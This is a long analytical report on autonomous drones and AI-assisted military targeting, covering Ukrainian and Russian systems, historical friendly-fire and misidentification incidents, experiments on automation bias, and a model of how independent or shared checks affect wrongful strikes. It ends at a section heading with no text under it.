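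Other systems search for targets first and involve a person afterwards, if at all. The P1-SUN, an interceptor drone made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, looks for Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. In a demonstration described by DroneXL (2026), the software found the target long before the pilot could have, marked it with a green square and flew the drone to it once the pilot let go of the controls. The company says it trained the system on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions and that its interceptors have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November.

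A person still approves the attack by letting go, but may have little to base the approval on. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda article about Ukrainian forces, quotes a comment praising AI because the operator may not even see a target that the software has found a kilometre away and marked with a square. The operator is then in much the same position as an air defence officer looking at a symbol marked "hostile missile". This is a bigger problem when the target is a vehicle on a road than when it is a Shahed, since few harmless aircraft resemble a Shahed and airliners no longer fly over Ukraine.

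According to CSIS, ZIR, another Ukrainian kit, can recognise infantry, tanks, artillery, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, and its maker is working towards drones that find and attack targets inside a set zone without a communications link. Recognising civilian cars could help a drone avoid them, or attack them because soldiers at the front often drive ordinary cars and vans. CSIS does not report which use the company intends. In either case, a minivan's shape does not reveal whether its passengers are soldiers or civilians.

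Like Harpy, these drones can also mistake a friendly target for an enemy one. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers, so a Ukrainian drone looking for a Russian T-72 could find a Ukrainian one. Keeping the search zone well behind enemy lines would reduce that risk if the drone's navigation works and the front has not moved.

Long-range drones seem to be moving in the same direction. CSIS found that the final approach of the Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian refineries, was mainly manual. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones whose onboard AI identifies military equipment in video and takes over the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). The two accounts may concern different drones, and the ministry has an interest in making its technology look advanced.

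### When nobody chose the object

At least one maker says its drones have already killed without a person choosing the target. In a test near Bakhmut in 2024, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line in an autonomous mode. "Everything it sees will be killed," the maker, Kokhanovskyy, said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report, says the test killed two Russian soldiers and calls it a one-off. It adds that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

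"Everything it sees" is about as broad as a class description can be. It would include a medic, a soldier trying to surrender or a villager who had stayed behind. The drones had no link and sent back no video, so somebody must have learned of the two deaths another way. A third death could easily have been missed if nobody wanted to report it. The account also comes from a manufacturer, two years later, and such a claim may help sell drones.

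Russia appears to have gone further in 2026. In *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, Kostenko (2026) reported on 3 July that a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash had seen mass use of an autonomous version of the Molniya drone in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Three days later, a Molniya exploded near a petrol station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

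Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise the same New York Times investigation, so they count as one source. Ukrainian officials and specialists told the newspaper that an operator programs the drone to fly to a site, such as a petrol station, where the drone selects an object by itself. They believed it had learned to recognise propane tanks. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but had no antennas for contact with an operator. Specialists said the computer's unencrypted data included terrain images and code listing the types of object to attack.

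The drone did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. If so, a flight failure moved the explosion, and the deaths do not show that the software misidentified its target. The operator had picked a civilian site, apparently on purpose. A deliberate choice like this is not a specification error, because the statement correctly described what the operator wanted to hit.

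The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong but comes from one side in the war. Missing antennas are hard to explain if the drone was not autonomous, and reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two other drones from the attack. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

These cases are still exceptions in the public record. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator's guidance. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

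### Misidentifications and makers' claims

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of one of these drones choosing and striking the wrong object, but that is weak evidence that it has not happened. A drone without a communications link leaves no video for investigators, the explosion destroys much of its computer, and neither army has much reason to announce that its software hit civilians.

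Most of the errors people describe are missed targets. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that human pilots often saw targets that the AI missed during trials on the battlefield (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). After Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones, the Russians put paint and tyres on their aircraft, apparently so that they wouldn't match the images in a drone's memory. In a separate Euromaidan Press article, a pilot who had tested AI targeting called it "raw, unfinished tech" and said it coped badly with moving vehicles.

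A drone that fails to recognize a tank is wasted, but it does not kill a bystander. But as with Lavender's cut-off, accepting weaker matches to find more tanks also means mistaking more tractors for tanks. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many people on both sides worry about false matches and friendly fire.

The makers' figures don't measure this risk. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said his software identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty, and showed pictures of vehicles with a percentage on each. Those percentages are the software's own confidence scores. To learn how often the software is wrong, someone would have to test it on thousands of scenes, many with no Russian vehicle, and count the mistakes.

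CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Even if accurate, these figures measure how often a drone reaches its target, so a drone that reaches a wrongly chosen car counts as a success.

### What contains a wrong description

Each of these weapons has some limit on where, for how long and how often it can act on a bad description.

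| Weapon | Place | Duration | Shots | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The gun's short reach around the ship | Until the crew changes the mode | 1,550 rounds before reloading | The crew can stop it, but probably not before the first burst |
| Harpy (original version) | The programmed search area | Hours | One warhead each | None by an operator |
| Drone locked on to a chosen object | Around that object | Usually a minute or two after the lock | One | Small corrections while the link holds |
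| Quadcopters in the 2024 test | Part of the front near Bakhmut | At most the battery life | Ten drones | None |
| Autonomous Molniya, as Ukrainian officials describe it | Around the programmed site | The final approach | One each, in groups of about six | None |

Phalanx is the most tightly limited in where it can engage targets, and its crew is on the same ship. But General Dynamics (2024) gives its firing rate as 3,000 or 4,500 shots a minute, which is 50 or 75 a second, so the gun can empty its magazine in 21 to 31 seconds. If a sailor takes three seconds to recognise a mistake and reach the switch, the gun will already have fired at least 150 rounds. The crew's ability to stop the gun therefore protects much better against a second burst than against the first.

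Harpy and the drones each carry one warhead, which strongly limits the damage a faulty target description can do in a single launch. The limit is weaker for a salvo, because every munition in it may carry the same description. It also weakens when munitions are cheap. An army with a few dozen expensive munitions will probably choose each search area with some care, but the Nvidia computer in the Molniya costs a few hundred dollars, and Russia has launched the drones in waves. Hundreds of drones could therefore carry the same faulty description of a propane tank before anyone examines the results.

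Limiting where a weapon can fire works only if the area contains few harmless things that match the target specification. The sea around the Jarrett was nearly empty, but its gun still hit one of the few ships it needed to avoid. A petrol station in a city is much smaller than the area Harpy might search, yet it is usually full of people. The size of the area matters less than what is likely to be in it, and people have to find that out before launch.

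Recall is the hardest limit to keep because it needs a radio link, and jamming is the main reason for removing one. The enemy can jam or perhaps deceive a drone's receiver. Removing the receiver prevents both, but it also prevents the drone's own side from stopping it. Limits on place and duration work without a link, because a drone can carry a map of where it may attack and a clock that disarms it after ten minutes. The limit on place, however, is only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its own position.

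## What experiments show about people checking machines

Nobody can check the output of a drone without a radio link, but most forces still have a person review a machine's output before a weapon fires, and count on that person to notice errors. Researchers have been testing how well people do this since the 1990s, first with students in flight simulators and more recently with soldiers and cadets.

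In some experiments people gave up correct answers because a machine gave a different one, and in others they hardly responded to the machine at all. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things.

### Two forms of automation bias

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can persist "even in the face of contradictory information". It leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as the Patriot crew did when it fired at a Tornado labelled as a missile. It also leads people to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Planners made this second kind of error if they assumed that the Minab entry was sound because Maven had not flagged it.

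Someone who knows less than a machine, and has good reason to think it is usually right, should normally follow its advice and will sometimes be wrong as a result without being biased. To demonstrate bias, an experimenter has to show that people had evidence against the advice or would have done better without it.

### Flight simulators in the 1990s

The best-known early experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help.

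The students without the aid did better. Some students with the aid missed events that it did not announce, and some followed its recommendations even when reliable instruments in front of them showed something else.

*Automation*, a related study from the same research programme, compared performance on identical events with and without an aid. The aid modestly improved people's performance on the events it handled correctly. But people made the omission errors because they had the aid, not because they were generally inattentive. Whether such an aid reduces mistakes overall therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious those failures are.

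Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of this research in 2010. They concluded that both experts and novices over-rely on automation, particularly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice or instructions do not prevent it. Their review covered cockpit alarms and similar aids, and long predates language models that can summarise a target file.

### Friend or enemy

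Later experiments used tasks closer to targeting. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to view a partly hidden aircraft.

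In most test rounds, participants then saw advice from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. They also described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. If the advice was wrong half the time, it would have contradicted them about half the time, so they would have changed their answer in somewhat under half of the disagreements. They changed their answers most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing.

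These figures measure how persuasive the advice was and provide little evidence of bias. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Many of them could barely do the task, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3,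 do not overlap.

The difference between the cadets and the public is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. The cadets had better practice scores (77 per cent against 52) and knew more about AI, but neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice in the statistical comparison of the groups. The difference may come from military training or from motivation, since the cadets received a little course credit for taking part and expect to do such work one day. The public group also came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier.

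### Changing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants saw eight aerial images, each for 0.65 seconds, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

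The robot's answers were random. It contradicted participants in half the rounds, whether or not they were right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, mostly from a university | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot answered | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot contradicted it | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot contradicted them | 53.8% | 41.3% |
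| Reversed the decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to a plain, text-only machine in 65.1 per cent. People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, while those who changed it had been 49 per cent confident.

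Participants did much worse than if they had ignored the robot, so this is better evidence of misplaced trust than the aircraft survey. But they had no way of discovering that the robot was guessing, because nobody told them which answers were right and they could not look at the symbols again. They rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, even though it had told them it was fallible. Deferring to it would have been sensible if its memory had been better than theirs.

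Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble military procedures. An analyst who doubts an identification can usually replay the video, so the experiment is closer to the situation of a drone pilot who glimpsed a vehicle before the picture broke up.

### Soldiers and cadets

An experiment with military participants found much less deference. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross showed proposed strikes to 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of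 automation bias but cautions that this is a single study.

That finding does not contradict the 20-second reviews that officers described in Gaza, because the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people. Officers could trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many of its targets, particularly if they also approved too many of the colleague's. To measure that, researchers would have to include proposed strikes they knew to be wrong and count the approvals. Participants also had no commander demanding more targets, and they knew that researchers were watching.

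In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian team asked officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. The cadets watched short films of a person approaching with a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some films had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels like those an AI vision system would add. The first 54 cadets saw clear films. Another 27 saw darker, blurred versions, because the researchers suspected that clear pictures had made the labels unnecessary.

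The table gives the estimated share of correct decisions when the person carried a weapon, so the correct decision was to shoot.

| Film | Wrong label | Correct label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a rifle, clear | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Person with a rifle, blurred | 87% | 90% | 70% |
| Person with a handgun, clear | 92% | 96% | 89% |
| Person with a handgun, blurred | 96% | 93% | 98% |

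None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, but with only 27 cadets in the second round, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The drop to 70 per cent without a label would matter a great deal if real. The cadets also knew in advance that some labels would be wrong, and few operators are warned so plainly.

The cadets did worst when the person in military clothing carried a camera instead of a rifle. The estimated share of correct decisions fell to 32 per cent in the clear films and 20 per cent in the blurred ones. Most cadets shot the person with the camera, which the researchers attribute to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels apparently prevented few of these mistakes, but the analysis estimated one average effect of labels across all the films in a series, so it could have hidden a benefit in the camera films.

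People may also be responding to advice in general, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of those with a robot changed their choice, as did 48 per cent of those with a human. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of these cadets may have changed their minds on their own. The choice also had no correct answer, so the experiment tested whether advice influenced the cadets but not how well they checked it.

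### Rejecting correct advice

People can also reject a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The gunship crew at Kunduz did this when they kept their sights on the hospital even though the aircraft's position system pointed to the intended building. Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes, saying that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. This goes too far, because Aegis had recorded the correct flight data but the airliner's track was labeled "assumed enemy".

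Operators who distrust a machine can cause as many deaths as those who trust it. If an operator working alone misidentifies 20 aircraft in 100 and a machine misidentifies 5, an operator who always ignores the machine makes 15 more mistakes than one who always follows it. Checking the machine helps only if the operator overrules it mainly when it is wrong.

It is unclear how common this error is, and the figures from Kahn and colleagues are probably too high. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds analysed and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make this error far more common than following wrong advice. They write that they analysed only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520 rounds. About half of those should have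 involved a contradiction, yet the analysis covers 516.

The count therefore seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's own answer, so there was nothing to change. If it didn't, cadets would have refused correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The estimates for following wrong advice are less affected, because nobody can switch to a wrong answer they have already given. Military training may still do little to reduce distrust, but this experiment is weak evidence of that.

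### What changes the result

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Knowledge also seemed to help people choose when to change their answers. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

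Skill at the task reduces reliance on advice. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. This is a reason to keep operators practising work that a machine normally does for them.

**Workload and time pressure** make people more likely to follow the machine, but the size of the effect depends on the task. In the aircraft survey, people switched their answers after AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with a worse view, so the survey can't separate the two effects. The rounds also lasted only seconds, so the older research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed is more relevant to an operator who has to watch several screens for hours.

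The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The well-tested adviser was just as likely to be wrong, so the claim about testing made the cadets readier to accept bad advice as well as good. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which it often would be outside the experiment. But people could place the same unjustified trust in a weapon that was tested against one country's missiles and then used in another country's airspace.

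**Explanations** can also either improve or weaken people's checking. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made people as willing to approve strikes proposed by the software as those proposed by human analysts. The detail consisted of three pieces of source data, according to a reader's comment on a blog post by Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. More approval is an improvement only if the strikes are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they lead people to verify an answer themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

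One such design makes people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest it because it reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. In their own experiment, however, participants committed to an answer first and then abandoned it in most disagreements with the robot. Answering first may still have helped somewhat, since there was no comparison group that saw the robot's answer first, but it was clearly not enough when people had no evidence to go back to.

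Accountability seems to help only when people feel accountable. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment in which some professional airline pilots were told they would have to answer for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more careful to begin with, so the result doesn't show that a commander could create the same habit by threatening punishment.

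**Practice with machine failures** is probably the most useful of these measures, although the evidence is indirect. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Seeing a machine fail apparently keeps people alert, but it can also make them reluctant to use a good machine, as Horowitz and Kahn note from earlier research. Training should therefore include enough correct outputs for people to learn which failures to expect, not only that failures happen. Even such training may not be enough, as Hawley found with Patriot crews.

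### How far the findings carry over

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the machine's labels themselves or drew its answers at random, so the results do not show how people respond to current AI models, which can argue for an answer and reply to objections. People might find a persuasive model harder to overrule, but questioning it might also reveal its mistakes.

The experiments also made errors very common. Holbrook's robot contradicted people in half the rounds, and the advice in the aircraft survey was wrong about as often. If a planner reviews 60 proposed targets a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, the planner will see a wrong target about once every 17 working days, after approving nearly a thousand good ones. If people relax with accurate machines, as Lyell and Coiera found, laboratory results may understate how often that planner would miss the wrong target. The three-month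 robot study lasted long enough to test this but had a different purpose.

Nobody in the experiments was in danger, whereas the Patriot crew believed that waiting to fire could get them killed. Fear might make people follow a warning they would otherwise doubt, but responsibility for real deaths might make them more careful than a student earning course credit. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

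Participants in these experiments were mostly students, cadets or members of the public, working alone. A targeting officer has colleagues, superiors and a legal adviser, any of whom may spot a mistake or discourage someone else from raising it. In the identification experiments, the researchers also knew the right answer immediately, whereas after a real strike it may take months to establish who was in the building, so an analyst can repeat the same mistake many times before learning of it.

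The recent military experiments almost entirely leave out errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect them, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. The best evidence on what people miss when a machine gives no alert still comes from flight simulator experiments in the 1990s. The gap is serious because a machine that applies a wrong target specification will usually raise no alarm.

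### When the specification is wrong

In nearly all the identification experiments, the error is in the machine's output. For example, the machine labels an aircraft as an enemy, but the aircraft's tail matches the friendly one in the guide. The guide is always right, so an attentive participant can catch the error by checking the aircraft against it.

Suppose the guide has the two tails swapped. A machine programmed from it will call friendly aircraft enemies, and a participant who carefully compares each tail with the guide will agree. Careful participants will then make more mistakes than careless ones, who will guess correctly half the time. A specification error is harder to see than a wrong output because the output matches the specification, and so does every check that relies on it. An explanation based on the same guide won't reveal the error either.

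Some of the remedies therefore look less promising here than they did against wrong outputs. More time would only let the participant compare the tails again. Distrust of AI might make someone reject the machine's answer, but that person would also reject it in rounds where the guide was correct. The participant needs an independent check, such as a flight plan showing that a friendly aircraft is due.

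A War on the Rocks commentary (2026) draws a similar distinction. In ordinary automation bias, a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. The commentary focuses more on AI-assisted work that narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. If a database lists a school only as part of a naval base, the screen does not show "school" as an option.

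Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could give participants a wrong guide in a few rounds, put a conflicting flight plan on another screen, and count how many people look at it and question the guide. They would also need to add a button for reporting that the guide is wrong, because participants in the aircraft, drone and gunner experiments could only choose between friend and enemy, or between shooting and holding fire.

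## Where errors were caught and where they multiplied

In the experiments, researchers set the machine's error rate. They can't do that in real incidents, but investigators can often trace where an error entered the engagement chain and which checks should have stopped it. The last column of the table gives the number of objects wrongly attacked, regardless of how many missiles or bombs each attack used.

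| Case | Type of error | Where it entered | Checks, and why each failed | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Identification error, encouraged by a broad standing order | Operators' reports of the airliner's code and height | Radio warnings: the pilot was probably not listening. Aegis data: officers relied on spoken reports. A nearby frigate: its captain kept quiet. | 1 |
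| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Specification error or technical failure | Phalanx's response to chaff | None between the match and the shot | 1 |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Mistimed order to fire | The gunnery officer's decision | The captain's supervision: investigators blamed him too. | 1 |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Specification error | An estimate from house numbers | Database review: both entries had the same origin. List of protected sites: the embassy's location was out of date. An officer's doubts: nobody removed the target. | 1 |
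| Kandahar, 2001 | Specification error | A GPS receiver that restarted on its own position | The controller: did not realise what the display showed. The bomber's crew: may not have known where the troops were. | 1 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Specification error and technical failure | Patriot's missile criteria | IFF: the jet's equipment had probably lost power. The crew: had a minute to decide and no wider view of the airspace. | 1 |
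| F/A-18, 2003 | Probably a technical failure | A false missile track | Other batteries: the same interference may have reached them. Standby: the order to leave it released the missiles. | 1 |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Identification error | The gunship crew's search by eye | Ground team: could see neither building. No-strike list: staff did not notice the match. | 1 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Wrong direction, then an identification error | Probably the launcher's alignment | Speed and height: the operator misjudged them. Permission to fire: he reportedly did not wait for it. | 1 |
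| Lavender, from 2023 | Specification and identification errors | Training labels, cut-off scores and phones | Sample test: officers kept changing the cut-off. The 20-second review: mainly confirmed the person's sex. | Unknown |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Identification error | The crew's reading of "unknown" tracks | IFF: it was failing and the watch did not know. Link 16: it was unreliable. Crew members: did not challenge the captain forcefully. | 2 |
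| Minab, 2026 | Specification error | A database entry that nobody updated | The 2019 note: it was in a separate tool. Warnings about old intelligence: staff reportedly ignored them. Final recheck: it is unclear whether it took place. | 1 |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Identification error, if a pilot fired | Reportedly a fighter pilot's judgement | Not public | 3 |

### Repeated errors and unused warnings

Most of these errors led to one wrong engagement each. In the two cases with more than one, people decided on each shot, if the press reports about Kuwait are right. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the Kuwaiti pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones when he fired three missiles at the American jets.

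There is no public record of Phalanx or Patriot attacking a second wrong object because of the same fault. This is only weak evidence against the simple claim that automatic weapons multiply errors, because the Jarrett's gun had few friendly objects within reach and commanders put Patriot launchers on standby soon after the Tornado's loss. Lavender is the case where one faulty description could have led to the most wrong attacks, and it is the only case without a count of them.

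In several cases in the table, someone already had the information that would have exposed the mistake. At Belgrade an officer doubted the target, at Minab an analyst had noted the school, at Kunduz the hospital was correctly on the no-strike list, and the captain of another ship near the Vincennes had judged the airliner harmless. In these cases the information needed to reach someone who could stop the attack, and better sensors would have added little.

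### Errors that people caught

On 17 April 1999, 20 days before the Belgrade bombing, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar (retold in Scharre 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). An officer in the aircraft was steering the weapon using its camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer diverted the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church but nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

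A satellite-guided bomb would have hit the coordinates given to the F-15E crew, whatever stood there. At Kunduz, such a bomb would probably not have hit the hospital. The F-15E crew had evidence from the camera that the coordinates were wrong, because a church looks nothing like a radar. The gunship crew was looking for a large building, and the hospital fit that description, so looking at it did not reveal the error.

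Scharre's other examples come from nuclear warning systems. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. In 1979 a training tape left in an American computer produced signs of a Soviet attack. Officers checked the early-warning radars and found nothing. The American radars and Petrov's knowledge of strategy were both independent of the systems that had gone wrong.

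The Gettysburg's second shot may belong with these cases. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated before impact. According to the aircrew's account in The War Zone, the pilot switched on the afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt the jet shake as the missile passed behind. If somebody on the cruiser sent a command to deactivate the missile, a person caught the error in time to save two lives; if not, the aircrew survived by luck. The reason the cruiser's crew held fire on a third jet could be just as instructive, but it does not appear to be public.

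### Why the record contains so many failures

Published investigations are biased toward failures. A navy opens an inquiry when it loses a jet, but nobody publishes a report when an analyst takes a target off a list. Every check in the table is one that failed, since a check that worked would usually have kept the case out.

Researchers therefore cannot judge from such cases how good the checks are. Suppose 100 wrong targets pass through two independent checks. If each check catches 90 per cent, one target gets through. If each catches only 10 per cent, 81 get through. Either way, an inquiry into any one of the resulting strikes will find that both checks failed. To tell good checks from bad ones, researchers would need a count of the errors that people caught, which armed forces rarely publish. The Israeli sources who said that officers had rejected hundreds of targets did not say how many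 wrong targets passed.

Whether an error leads to an inquiry also depends partly on who the victim is. An air force notices at once when one of its jets fails to return, but soldiers who kill a civilian they have wrongly listed as a militant may record the death as a success.

Even thorough investigators may not ask about software. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, has reviewed hundreds of US military assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a strike on 2 February 2024, a US military spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then said it was not possible to determine whether anyone had. The public record therefore can't show how often AI contributed to wrong strikes.

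### A model of checks and delay

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much the checks matter. Suppose 2,000 friendly flights a day pass air defence batteries that share one faulty class description, and each flight has a 1 in 500 chance of matching it. That makes four false matches a day on average. Crews put each match through two checks, and each check misses 10 per cent of false matches.

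If the checks are independent, both miss the same false match one time in 100, which leads to 0.04 wrong shots a day. Suppose instead that in half the cases both checks rely on the same source, perhaps because headquarters sees only what the battery has sent it. In those cases, both miss the false match 10 per cent of the time. Two of the day's four false matches then lead to 0.2 wrong shots, and the other two lead to 0.02. The total is 0.22, or 5.5 times as many as with independent checks.

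| Checks | Wrong shots a day | Wrong shots in 10 days | Average wait for the first | Average total if engineers fix the fault five days after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 0.04 | 0.4 | 25 days | 1.2 |
| Two, sharing a source in half the cases | 0.22 | 2.2 | 4.5 days | 2.1 |
| One | 0.4 | 4 | 2.5 days | 3 |
| None | 4 | 40 | 6 hours | 21 |

If the second check always shares its source with the first, the rate is 0.4, the same as with one check. Separating the sources can also lower the rate more than improving the checks. If both checks in the second row missed only 5 per cent of false matches, the rate would fall from 0.22 to about 0.1. With separate sources and no improvement to the checks, it would fall to 0.04.

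Scharre describes a physical example of shared failure at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. The plant had backup generators in case it lost grid power, and walls to keep out floods. These safeguards looked separate, but one earthquake both cut the power and caused a tsunami, which went over the walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators.

The time until correction matters as much as the number of checks. With no checks, a fault causes 40 wrong shots if it lasts ten days and one if it lasts six hours. With two independent checks, crews catch an average of 3.96 of the four false matches each day. If they report what they catch, engineers could learn of the fault on the first day, more than three weeks before the first loss would occur on average. If crews hold fire without reporting the false match, nobody may look at the target description until an aircraft is lost. In 2003, crews at different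 Patriot sites were not telling one another about the anomalies they saw.

The model doesn't account for enemy attacks. A check that delays a shot at a friendly jet can also delay a shot at an enemy missile, so removing a check may save lives during a heavy attack. The model also treats each flight as an independent chance of a match. In reality, the matches might all come from one aircraft type or approach route, and the fault could stay hidden until someone uses that route.

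### Separate slips and one shared error

A shared rule can produce the same average number of errors as separate decisions but carry a very different risk, as with the ten friendly aircraft in the opening section. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 engagements. If different people decide on each one, each decision might have a separate 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If one rule governs them all, there might instead be a 1 per cent chance that the rule is wrong and that all 1,000 engagements are wrong as a result.

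Both versions average ten wrong engagements. With separate slips, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 3, so the force will nearly always make between 1 and 20 mistakes. The standard deviation rises to about 99 with the shared rule, because the force has a 99% chance of making no mistakes and a 1% chance of making 1,000.

A good record is therefore weak evidence that a shared rule is sound. If a force wrote a new rule of this kind for each of 50 campaigns, there would be a 60 per cent chance that all 50 went perfectly. If errors occurred independently instead, even one perfect campaign would be very unlikely.

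Real forces fall between these extremes, because crews share training, orders and intelligence. For *n* engagements with error rate *p*, and a correlation *r* between errors in any two of them, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The separate slips have *r* = 0 and the shared rule has *r* = 1. Over 1,000 engagements, an *r* of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 10, more than three times its value for separate slips.

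### Scharre's argument about operational risk

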